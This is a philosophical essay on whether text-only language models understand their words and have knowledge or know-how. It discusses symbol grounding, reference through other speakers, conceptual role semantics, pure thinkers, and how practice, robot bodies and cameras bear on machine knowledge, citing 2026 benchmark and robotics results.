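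In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), Collins accepted that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, such as chess and mathematical problems, where the rules are fixed or other people have already cleaned the data. Some of these discoveries, he adds, are beyond human endurance. But researchers at the frontier have to decide what counts as data, and he thinks only a member of a community can do this. He could therefore grant that a model plays chess well and still say that writing a good review or judging a new experiment takes a different kind of intelligence.

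It is unclear that this counts against know-how in the model. If a person draws her intelligence from her groups, as the thermometer comparison suggests, then drawing on the same groups through their writing doesn't distinguish the model from her. Collins and Thorne mention the possibility that human understanding consists of the same kind of absorption, but decline to pursue it. They also accept that a model able to handle speech might one day join an expert group and learn as Collins did. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacks that too.

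Some of the skills that concern Collins and Thorne involve text but leave no written record. A physicist who decides within a minute that a paper isn't worth reading usually writes nothing about it, so a model can learn of her decision only indirectly, for instance from the paper's lack of citations. Collins and Thorne allow that models might stumble on similar criteria this way, but physicists would not be happy to rely on them, because every radical new idea also starts out with no citations.

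## Does a system that has never perceived anything understand its own words?

Collins attributes the failures of language models to inadequate socialization, not to their lack of senses. Many other critics think the lack of senses matters, and that a machine that has never perceived anything is much worse off than Mary in her room. Mary didn't know what red looks like, but she had seen grey things, sat on chairs and drunk water, and few doubt that she understood the word "tomato". A text-only model has had no such experiences. If it lacks only what Mary lacked, it can still know that tomatoes grow on vines, but if it understands none of its words, it knows no facts about tomatoes, however good its answers are.

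### The case for the larger loss

Russell's principle of acquaintance, read as a condition on understanding, implies that a system that has never perceived anything lacks understanding of its own words as well as acquaintance with the things they describe. The worry that such a system lacks understanding does not depend on Russell's theory of judgement.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its modern form in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language finds each word defined only by more words in that language. *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* gives the example of a circle, defined as the set of points at an equal distance from a single point. A point is something like a pixel in a vast space, so the reader has to look up "pixel" and "space", and so on. People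 don't have to keep looking up definitions because they have seen dots and felt pinpricks.

Harnad held that some symbols need grounding, a connection to the things they stand for that comes through the senses and not only through other symbols. Other words can then be learned from the grounded ones. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", much as Martha could work out cherry red from two reds she had seen. A text-only model seems to have no grounded words to start from.

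In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that cannot see the islands taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

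Small talk goes well, because the octopus has intercepted plenty of it. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope and couldn't follow the instructions, but it can reply with the sort of compliment B used to send, which may satisfy A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has intercepted nothing like this, and it can't work out how to use sticks without knowing what they are. Bender and Koller conclude that the earlier messages made sense only because A gave them meaning.

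The octopus story has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form (text without the things it is about) would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". The octopus had overheard only two people, but text-only models have now read many accounts of bears, sticks and emergencies, and they can give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller can always ask for a more sensitive test, but that reply gets weaker each time a model passes.

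Their argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. They take meaning to be a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude, in a passage quoted in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, that training on it "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". The words "in principle" seem too strong. Writers often explain what they meant, or describe what happened when they were misunderstood, and a child can't observe other people's intentions directly either. But a child does see what people are looking at and reaching for when they speak, and it is fair to ask what replaces that evidence for a model.

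### Reference through other speakers

One reply is that the words were connected to the world long before the model was trained on them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result.

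Suppose Luke has read only one short article about Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano, which he learned from it, is true of Gödel instead. He couldn't tell the two men apart. He still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke developed this account of names in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* in 1980. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a chain of communication: a speaker can talk about Napoleon because her use of the name descends from earlier uses, even if she is radically wrong about who he was. This contradicts Russell's view that she could think of Napoleon only through a description that fits him.

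Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so the word still means beeches when they use it. They rely on experts to settle which trees the word covers. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but each was talking about the liquid on their own planet. Theories of this kind are called externalist because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind.

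If Kripke and Putnam are right, the words in a model's training text have histories that connect them to Peano and to beeches, so the text is more than a collection of shapes. A model trained on Luke's article might refer to Peano as successfully as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. They take the fact that chatbots converse in ordinary ways as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that it does.

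The strongest doubt concerns intentions. Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to refer to the same thing as the person she learned it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature. So under externalism a speaker can refer to Peano without knowing about him, but she still needs the intention, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything.

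Millière and Buckner survey the answers. Steffen Koch argues that designers built these systems to carry on the patterns of earlier use, so their design fills the role that Kripke gave to the speaker's intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention, since people sometimes refer involuntarily and can pass on a name by mechanical repetition. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald propose that a model's sentences have meaning derived from the human writing that produced them. They acknowledge that this view has trouble with names that models invent, for example for the parts of a picture they have just drawn in typed characters, because no earlier speaker used those names for those things. They answer that a model has intentions if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes intentions to it.

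These replies make it plausible that a model's words are about the world, but they don't show that the model understands them. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, though the photocopier understands nothing. The examples also involve people who already understand a great deal. Luke knows what a person and a proof are, and the speaker who confuses elms with beeches knows what a tree is. They show that someone who already understands many words can very easily add another, whereas Harnad's problem is how to acquire the first ones.

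### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. They note that "justice" has no clear object to point to and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing at all, yet both are meaningful. People's writing reflects how they connect such concepts, so a model could learn the connections from text.

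Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with the theory that a concept's meaning depends on its connections to other concepts. If it depends on all of them, changing any belief threatens to change the meaning of every word. Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, also required that concepts connect sensory inputs to behaviour. It is also uncertain whether the statistical relations a model learns are the ones that determine meaning. The words "rain" and "umbrella" often occur together, but rain implies wet ground, not an umbrella. A model has to learn which connections are inferences, and researchers can test whether it has by asking questions whose answers depend on the difference.

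On Earth and Twin Earth, "water" has the same connections to "river", "thirst" and "rain" but refers to different liquids, so the network of concepts can't fix what the word refers to, though a chain of use can. Piantadosi and Hill could therefore accept Mandelkern and Linzen's account of reference and add their own account of what it takes to grasp a word. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker may have to be able to draw suitable inferences to refer at all. They expect this to be easy for a language model, because connections between words are what it learns best.

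This combined view predicts that a system without perception loses more understanding of some words than of others. Understanding "justice" or "prime number" may require little more than handling the word's connections well. Understanding "red" seems to require something else, since Invert's colours had the right relations to one another but may have looked quite different from everyone else's.

### Could anything think without senses?

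Chalmers reaches a similar result by asking whether thought needs senses in the first place. He reconstructs the critics' argument as follows:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Nothing can really think unless it has senses.
3. So language models can't really think.

To reject the second premise, he needs only a possible thinker that has never sensed anything, which he calls a pure thinker. Avicenna described an early version of the idea in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna thought the man would affirm that he existed but not that he had limbs. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses he isn't using.

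Chalmers imagines a system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction, which Chalmers takes as a reason to think it possible unless something defeats the inference. A hidden essence of thinking might defeat it. If science found that all human thinking consists of some process that requires senses, we might say that the arithmetical system was not really thinking, just as a substance that resembles water but isn't H2O is not really water. Chalmers replies that no current theory gives us good reason to expect such a finding. The evidence suggests that some concepts depend on the senses, and that some thought depends on the environment and some on the body, but it doesn't support the claim that all thought does.

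A pure thinker could also think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers then considers a thinker that receives sentences as input, though not through hearing or sight. It could pick up the concept of Barack Obama from sentences about him, as people do from newspapers, because the name's history traces back to him. It could also learn scientific laws and a good deal of history from testimony, but its grasp of "red" would still be like Mary's.

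Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, but he doesn't claim that they do think. His argument seems strong for arithmetic. It is weaker for everything else, because a critic who believes that meaning needs grounding will say that Chalmers has only described a thinker without senses pondering the causes of its thoughts, not really conceived of one.

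Chalmers supposes that the pure thinker is conscious and experiences its own thinking and reasoning, which may not be true of a language model. On Russell's view, people are acquainted with what goes on in their own minds, so the pure thinker is acquainted with something and is no counterexample to the principle that someone acquainted with nothing understands nothing. If a language model isn't conscious, anyone who sides with Russell can accept Chalmers's example and still deny that the model understands a word. If it is conscious, Russell's principle no longer counts so clearly against it. The argument from missing senses therefore depends partly on whether the model is conscious, which nobody can settle by listing what it has not perceived.

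### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models produce accurate sentences about the world but argue that they work around the grounding problem without solving it. Their account compares two routes from a question to an answer. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable writing, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

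P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

that is, if everything in it is something the person could also have got from the writing. An airline's chatbot fails this test if it states the real refund policy and adds an invented one. So does a payment company's support chatbot that gives a correct lesson in programming, because the documents it is supposed to rely on don't cover programming. Soundness here means support from human sources, which is not the same as truth.

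In the diagram by Floridi and colleagues, an arrow from the person to the world stands for experience, and the model's route has no such arrow. Even the step of interpreting the model's output as a proposition is left to the human reader. People saw snow, felt it and wrote that it is white, and the model reproduces the patterns in what they wrote. According to Floridi and colleagues, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They borrow the term "epistemic parasitism" from Harnad to describe this.

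The diagram doesn't prove this conclusion, since it is drawn with the reader already doing the interpreting. Floridi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their formalism proves nothing, and defend it as a neutral map for locating rival views. Their philosophical argument has to stand by itself, so they need to explain how the model differs from most people, who also learned the capital of France from other people's sentences. Floridi and colleagues count the human reader's knowledge as grounded because she belongs to a community of knowers connected to Paris. But Mandelkern and Linzen describe the model as connected to Paris through that community too. The difference must then lie in the reader's other experience, such as walking around towns and dealing with officials, which she can use to understand the sentence. This is Harnad's requirement of a first-hand base, and nobody has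 said how large the base must be or why a fact several steps removed from it should count as known.

They have a separate argument, based on responsibility. Following Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, they hold that making a claim means taking on a responsibility to defend it if someone asks for reasons. When people mark down a model's answer, training adjusts its weights, but on their view the model doesn't treat the mark as a reason it could accept or reject. This may be a good reason to deny that models assert anything, but it has little to do with perception, since a robot with excellent eyesight could also fail to treat corrections as reasons.

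Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that training can connect a model's internal states to the world. On the theories that Millière and Buckner describe, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, helps to guide behaviour, and has the function of carrying that information, which allows it to be wrong. Predicting text seems to give states the function of tracking text. Mollo and Millière argue that when people then reward accurate answers, the states that help to get the facts right acquire the function of tracking facts. Floridi and colleagues reply that this tracking still depends on what human authors had already grounded. They are right, but a historian who knows the Roman Republic entirely from documents depends on other people's grounding in the same way.

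### Worldly and instrumental knowledge

Some philosophers have tried to describe the kind of knowledge a language model has instead of deciding whether it has the human kind. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call ordinary human knowledge "worldly". People have mental models that preserve the structure of real things and processes, and they use these to answer questions. If asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, a person can work it out by thinking about how objects move. Yildirim and Paul credit language models with "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to perform a wide range of tasks well. For example, a model learns that "TL;DR" calls for a summary, and uses such cues to work out what task it faces.

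When asked ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When the question used "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Anyone who understood why one arrangement is more stable would give the same answer in either wording. GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the result is more useful as an illustration of this distinction than as a description of current systems.

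Yildirim and Paul also asked whether predicting words could produce a world model. Training has to compress a huge amount of text into a limited number of weights, and one efficient way to do this would be to recover the process that generated the text. They called this a "leap of faith", but they had one good example of it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on randomly played games of Othello to predict legal moves. The network was never shown a board, but the researchers could read the state of every square from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This took more than a million training examples for a game with 64 easily named squares. Yildirim and Paul doubted that ordinary text covers the physical world so densely.

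Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole proposal. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what animals learn about the results of their own actions. If lights appear on a wall in the repeating order green, yellow, red, you can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the sequence, or what would change it. On their view, people come to understand causes by acting and watching others act, and prediction alone can't provide that understanding.

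The example shows that a sequence by itself may not reveal its cause. But text is a richer source than coloured lights, since it includes statements about what causes what and reports of what happened when somebody intervened. A person who reads that a traffic light is making the pattern learns its cause without touching anything. Goddu and colleagues could answer that she understands the statement only because she has acted on other things, so the dispute again depends on whether understanding requires some first-hand experience. Their comparison of models with tools is less convincing. They say that models perform our tasks and have none of their own, but a hired translator also performs other people's tasks, and we don't conclude that she knows no French. Their argument needs models not to be agents, and calling models tools already assumes this.

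Later writers have attacked this kind of dismissal more generally. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), object to the word "just" in "just next-token predictors" because it dismisses a system without specifying which capacity it lacks. They draw a comparison with evolution, which selected only for reproductive success and still produced minds. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that language carries abstractions worked out over many generations, so a powerful enough learner exposed to it will acquire a compressed model of the world. Their argument supports Yildirim and Paul's leap, though how much of the world the model covers remains an empirical question.

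*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that our everyday habit of crediting models with mental states is a reasonable starting point for states such as knowledge and belief, provided we understand those states in a metaphysically undemanding way. It finds no decisive argument against crediting models with mental states. On this understanding of knowledge, a text-only model could know that tomatoes grow on vines whether or not it is conscious. Stalnaker's account of human belief is similarly undemanding.

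Yildirim and Paul thought that in most realistic settings a language model's knowledge would be mainly instrumental and would reflect only some of the structure of the world, much as a program can translate between two languages without modelling what the sentences are about. Running a world model can also take a lot of computation. A detailed simulation of moving objects may need as much computation as a language model does, and a coarser grasp is good enough for most tasks. They suggested that how much of the world a model recovers depends on a trade-off between the computation required and the demands of its tasks.

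People also rely on coarse models. A sailor who reads the time of high water from a tide table need not know how the moon and the shape of the coast produce it, but most of us would say she knows when the tide will turn. She does have some model of the sea, since she knows what a tide is and what it does to a boat. A text-only model that gives the same time may have a good deal of this knowledge or much less, and researchers can investigate which by looking for internal structures like the Othello board.

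For Yildirim and Paul, a system has worldly knowledge if it uses a model that matches the world, whether or not it has had contact with the things the model represents. By their definition, a system that had never perceived anything could have worldly knowledge if it learned the right structure from text, as the Othello network learned the board. Floridi and colleagues would still call such knowledge borrowed, because only the people who wrote the text perceived the things it describes.

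## Would cameras, robot bodies or practice give a machine the missing knowledge?

Floridi and colleagues say a language model's knowledge is borrowed because the model lacks the direct link to the world that experience gives a person, which their diagram shows as an arrow. Engineers can try to supply that link by attaching a camera to the model, letting it move a robot's arm, or making it practise a task and correcting it. Most leading systems have now had at least one of these. It is fairly easy to find out whether this improves know-how, by checking whether the machine gets better at the task, but much less clear how to check whether a machine knows what red looks like.

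### Practice and correction

In pretraining, the right answer is already in the text, and each adjustment makes the model more likely to continue as the writer did. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of names. The model writes eight programs, and an automatic test finds that two of them work. If a working program scores 1 and a broken one 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common method, each attempt then changes the weights in proportion to

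(R − R̄) × ∇ log P(attempt)

Here R is the attempt's score and R̄ is the average score. P(attempt) is the probability the model gave to writing exactly that program, and ∇ log P(attempt) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. R − R̄ is 0.75 for the two working programs and −0.25 for the six broken ones, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the working ones and less likely to write programs like the broken ones.

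The model gets a score and no explanation, so it is not learning from testimony, even though it works with text throughout. It is more like Hannah practising on the bicycle than Hannah listening to Bill explain how to ride. Its learning also comes closer to what Ryle wanted from an intelligent capacity, since the model learns from its own earlier performances. Practice alone can be enough. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

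### Where practice works best

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) estimate models' time horizons on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the best horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

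In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

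No one had written these proofs before, so the models can't have learned them from testimony. Writing a proof is also doing mathematics, not describing it. Anyone who says a human mathematician knows how to prove things because of her proofs needs a reason to treat Claude differently. The quality of the proof isn't in question, but an intellectualist might find a reason by looking inside the network for the states that guided it.

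These achievements don't show how much a model can learn from text alone, because the leading models have also learned from images, practised by reinforcement learning, and used tools such as programs that run their code. A text-only model that went through reinforcement learning would show what text and practice can do together. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare a base model with the same model after practice, as they can with Olmo 3.

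Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and explains that automatic checking makes these subjects natural targets for reinforcement learning. METR also set tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

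Collins would probably see this as support for his view that judgement comes from belonging to a group of experts. A simpler explanation is that nobody has a reliable way to score research ideas, so the models have had little useful practice at coming up with them. One could test this by training a model on the verdicts of experienced researchers and checking whether its judgement improves on new cases. Improvement would count against the idea that a model has to join the group, although Collins could reply that the researchers had made it a member by marking its work.

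The time horizons also leave out much of what Collins cares about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee two hours, rather than someone who knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, though these require success 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than 50 per cent.

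### Robots

A text-only model can't know how to load a dishwasher in Stanley and Williamson's sense, because there is no way for it to load one. With a robot body, there is such a way, and the model can try to learn it.

Robots learn largely by imitation. A person guides a robot through a task by remote control, or films herself doing it, and the recording pairs each picture with the movement that came next. A network learns to predict the movement from the picture and usually an instruction such as "fold the towel", much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind introduced its latest one in November in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

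Recordings mostly show people doing things correctly. If a robot trained on them drifts a centimetre off course, it may soon reach a position that no recording includes, with no example of how to recover. A robot that gets each of 100 movements right 99 per cent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes the task only 37 per cent of the time. Ryle expected a person with know-how to correct her own mistakes, and practice is a good way to learn that. Because a falling robot can break, robots do much of this practice in simulation. A program calculates how a simulated body would move, and reinforcement learning rewards the robot for, say, staying upright. Engineers vary the friction and the weights of objects so that what the robot learns will also work on a real floor.

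Written physics could contain enough for a machine to learn to ride a bicycle, provided that the machine practised in a simulation and didn't only read the equations. Polanyi's rule for cyclists is no use to a beginner, but a programmer could combine it with the rest of the mechanics to simulate a bicycle, and a machine could learn to ride it by practising thousands of times. This works only as well as people can state the physics, and the motion of wet cloth is much harder to calculate than that of a wheel.

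Training on film of people's movements can greatly improve a robot's performance. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the robotics company Figure is paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry, and plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), Figure's humanoid robots completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished task counted. A model trained without the data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. This fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that people seldom describe their movements in words, since a film shows much about folding a towel that no one would bother to write down.

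Robots still have difficulty using human-like hands. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports DeepMind's results for the version before the latest one. A two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 per cent of the time, while a human-like hand succeeded with a ziplock bag only 40 per cent of the time.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems across several robot benchmarks and puts general language models first and second, ahead of every model built specially for robots. These language models control a robot by writing programs. Across 21 of them, robot skill and coding skill had a rank correlation of 0.81, so much of the ability seems to come from a textual skill. But the two leaders do far better than their coding scores predict. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, thinks their developers have been training them specifically for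 robots, though public results aren't enough to confirm it. Performance on real robots is still poor. On one benchmark, the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could write notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. In 90 attempts, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher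 rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

This set-up is almost the reverse of H.M.'s, since he kept his improvement from day to day but forgot the facts about the task. The models began each new scene with only a copy of their files, so anything they kept from practice must have come through what they wrote. Their files could include programs, which break a task into steps that the robot can carry out, as Pavese's practical senses do. A written program can therefore pass on some bodily know-how from one run to the next, at least to a machine that can already run the program, though here it didn't pass on enough to do the laundry.

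### LeCun's sum

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for processing images, thinks text can't be a machine's main source of knowledge. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI, a company that builds "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun argues that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

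He supports this with a calculation that he repeated in an interview in November, reported for the Chinese news site DoNews by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion, and a token takes about three bytes to store. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve has carried about two megabytes a second to the brain. So:

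- Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
- Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to about 100 terabytes. Olmo 3, a smaller model, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 16 terabytes, a seventh of what the child has seen. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training only on text, because text captures a narrow and abstract part of what people know.

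The arithmetic is roughly right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for one minute receives 120 megabytes through her eyes. On LeCun's figures that equals 40 million tokens, or several hundred books, yet she learns almost nothing from it. Much of what the eyes send is nearly identical from one moment to the next, whereas writers try not to repeat themselves. LeCun's defenders can reply that this repetition is useful. A child can learn that objects continue to exist when she can't see them by watching a ball roll behind a chair and come out the other side, but she needs many similar views to learn it. That is a good reply, but it implies that what matters is how much a learner can extract from the data, which multiplying hours by megabytes doesn't measure.

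Children born blind are a more serious problem for the argument. They receive little or none of the 115 terabytes, yet they grow up with a good understanding of objects, causes and other people, and even of why bananas are the same colour as each other and cars are not. This shows that the number of bytes reaching the eyes can't be what makes a child understand the world. It doesn't show that text is enough, because blind children also have touch, hearing and movement.

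LeCun also needs to show that sight or action teaches things that text leaves out. Figure's robots and Xu and colleagues' movement ratings are better evidence for this than the sum is. He has tried to show it by experiment too. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, the kind of data matters more than the size of the model. Yet the language models at the top of Playground's robot ranking suggest that training on text gives a machine a good start in the physical world once it has a camera and a body. This doesn't contradict LeCun's conclusion, which is about systems trained only on text.

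### Would a camera teach a machine what red looks like?

A digital image usually reaches a network as three numbers for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue light. A pure red pixel might arrive as 255, 0, 0. A text-only model can receive the same three numbers from a guide to web design. With a camera, tomatoes cause the numbers, in great quantity, and the system can use them to find things. The eye sends the brain only electrical pulses, so it is a weak objection that a machine receives "only numbers". Theories of Mary differ on what else has to happen for the machine to know what red looks like.

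In *What RoboMary Knows* (2007), Dennett develops his view that a complete description would be enough, even without a colour camera. RoboMary is a robot whose model normally has colour vision, but she has black-and-white cameras until her colour ones arrive. The rest of her colour system is in place, including registers that would store a code for each colour. She knows everything about how robots like her work, so she writes a program that looks up the colour of whatever is in front of her and puts the right code in the register. When she looks at a ripe tomato through her black-and-white cameras, her system now treats it as red.

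Many people will feel that RoboMary has cheated by giving herself the experience, so Dennett considered a second RoboMary whose colour registers are locked. She builds a simulation of a robot like herself, shows it a tomato in colour, and works out every difference between its resulting state and her own when she looks at the same tomato. Then she adjusts everything except her registers to match the simulation's state. Her registers have never held the code for red, but she reacts in every way as if she had just seen it. Dennett thinks that she now knows what seeing red is like and will learn nothing when her colour cameras arrive.

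The same objection applies to RoboMary. She learned from her theory how to put herself into a certain state, which seems to be either an experience of red or what such an experience leaves behind. If a surgeon planted a memory of red in Mary's brain, Mary would know what red is like, but nobody would say that she had worked it out from her textbooks. Dennett can answer that RoboMary used only what she knew and her ability to act on it, and that Mary differs only in being unable to rewire her own brain. But the objection still seems right about what the theory contains, because RoboMary had all of it before she adjusted herself, and the adjustment seems to be what made the difference.

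A text-only model is in a much worse position than RoboMary. It has neither a complete science of colour vision, which nobody has, nor an unused colour system that a camera could feed. Even so, when it processes a sentence about a ripe tomato, it enters a state that disposes it to write much of what sighted people write about tomatoes. For Dennett, this could be part of knowing what red is like. The model still lacks the nonverbal dispositions, such as picking the ripe tomato out of a bowl. A camera and an arm could supply these, and on his view there would then be no further question about whether the machine really knew what red is like.

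If Mary learns a non-physical fact, as Jackson originally argued, a text-only model lacks that fact, and examining a model with a camera can't reveal whether it has it. Jackson held in 1982 that qualia have no physical effects, so nothing the machine did or wrote would depend on them. Flanagan suggested that the missing fact is physical but can't be put into words. In that case, a text-only model could never learn it by reading, and a model with a camera could learn it only if processing images put it in the right sort of physical state, which might have to be much like a human brain's.

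Lewis's ability hypothesis is the easiest theory to test on machines. It says that knowing what red is like requires the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of red. A text-only model can label the code for red correctly, but Mary could do that too with an instrument that printed the code. The model can't recognise red by sight because it only takes in text. It can write a program that draws Mary's grey door in red, but it can't picture the red door. It therefore fails at least one part of the test. A model that can process and generate images does much better. It can tell red from orange in a photograph, keep track of a shade from one picture to another, and produce a picture of the door painted red.

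Photo-editing software can store an exact shade, find every matching dot in a picture and repaint a door, yet it surely doesn't know what red is like. Lewis has two ways of excluding it. He can say that the abilities that make up this knowledge must belong to something that thinks, such as something that can imagine the door in another colour and decide whether it would look better. Multimodal models plausibly meet that condition. Or he can insist that the abilities concern experiences, so that recognising red paint isn't enough. This second demand is less mysterious than it sounds, because Lewis identified mental states by their typical causes and effects. On his view, a machine state that is caused by red things and leads to the usual judgements and choices would be a good candidate for an experience of red. Philosophers who think an experience involves more than that will say that having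 such a state doesn't show that the machine experiences red.

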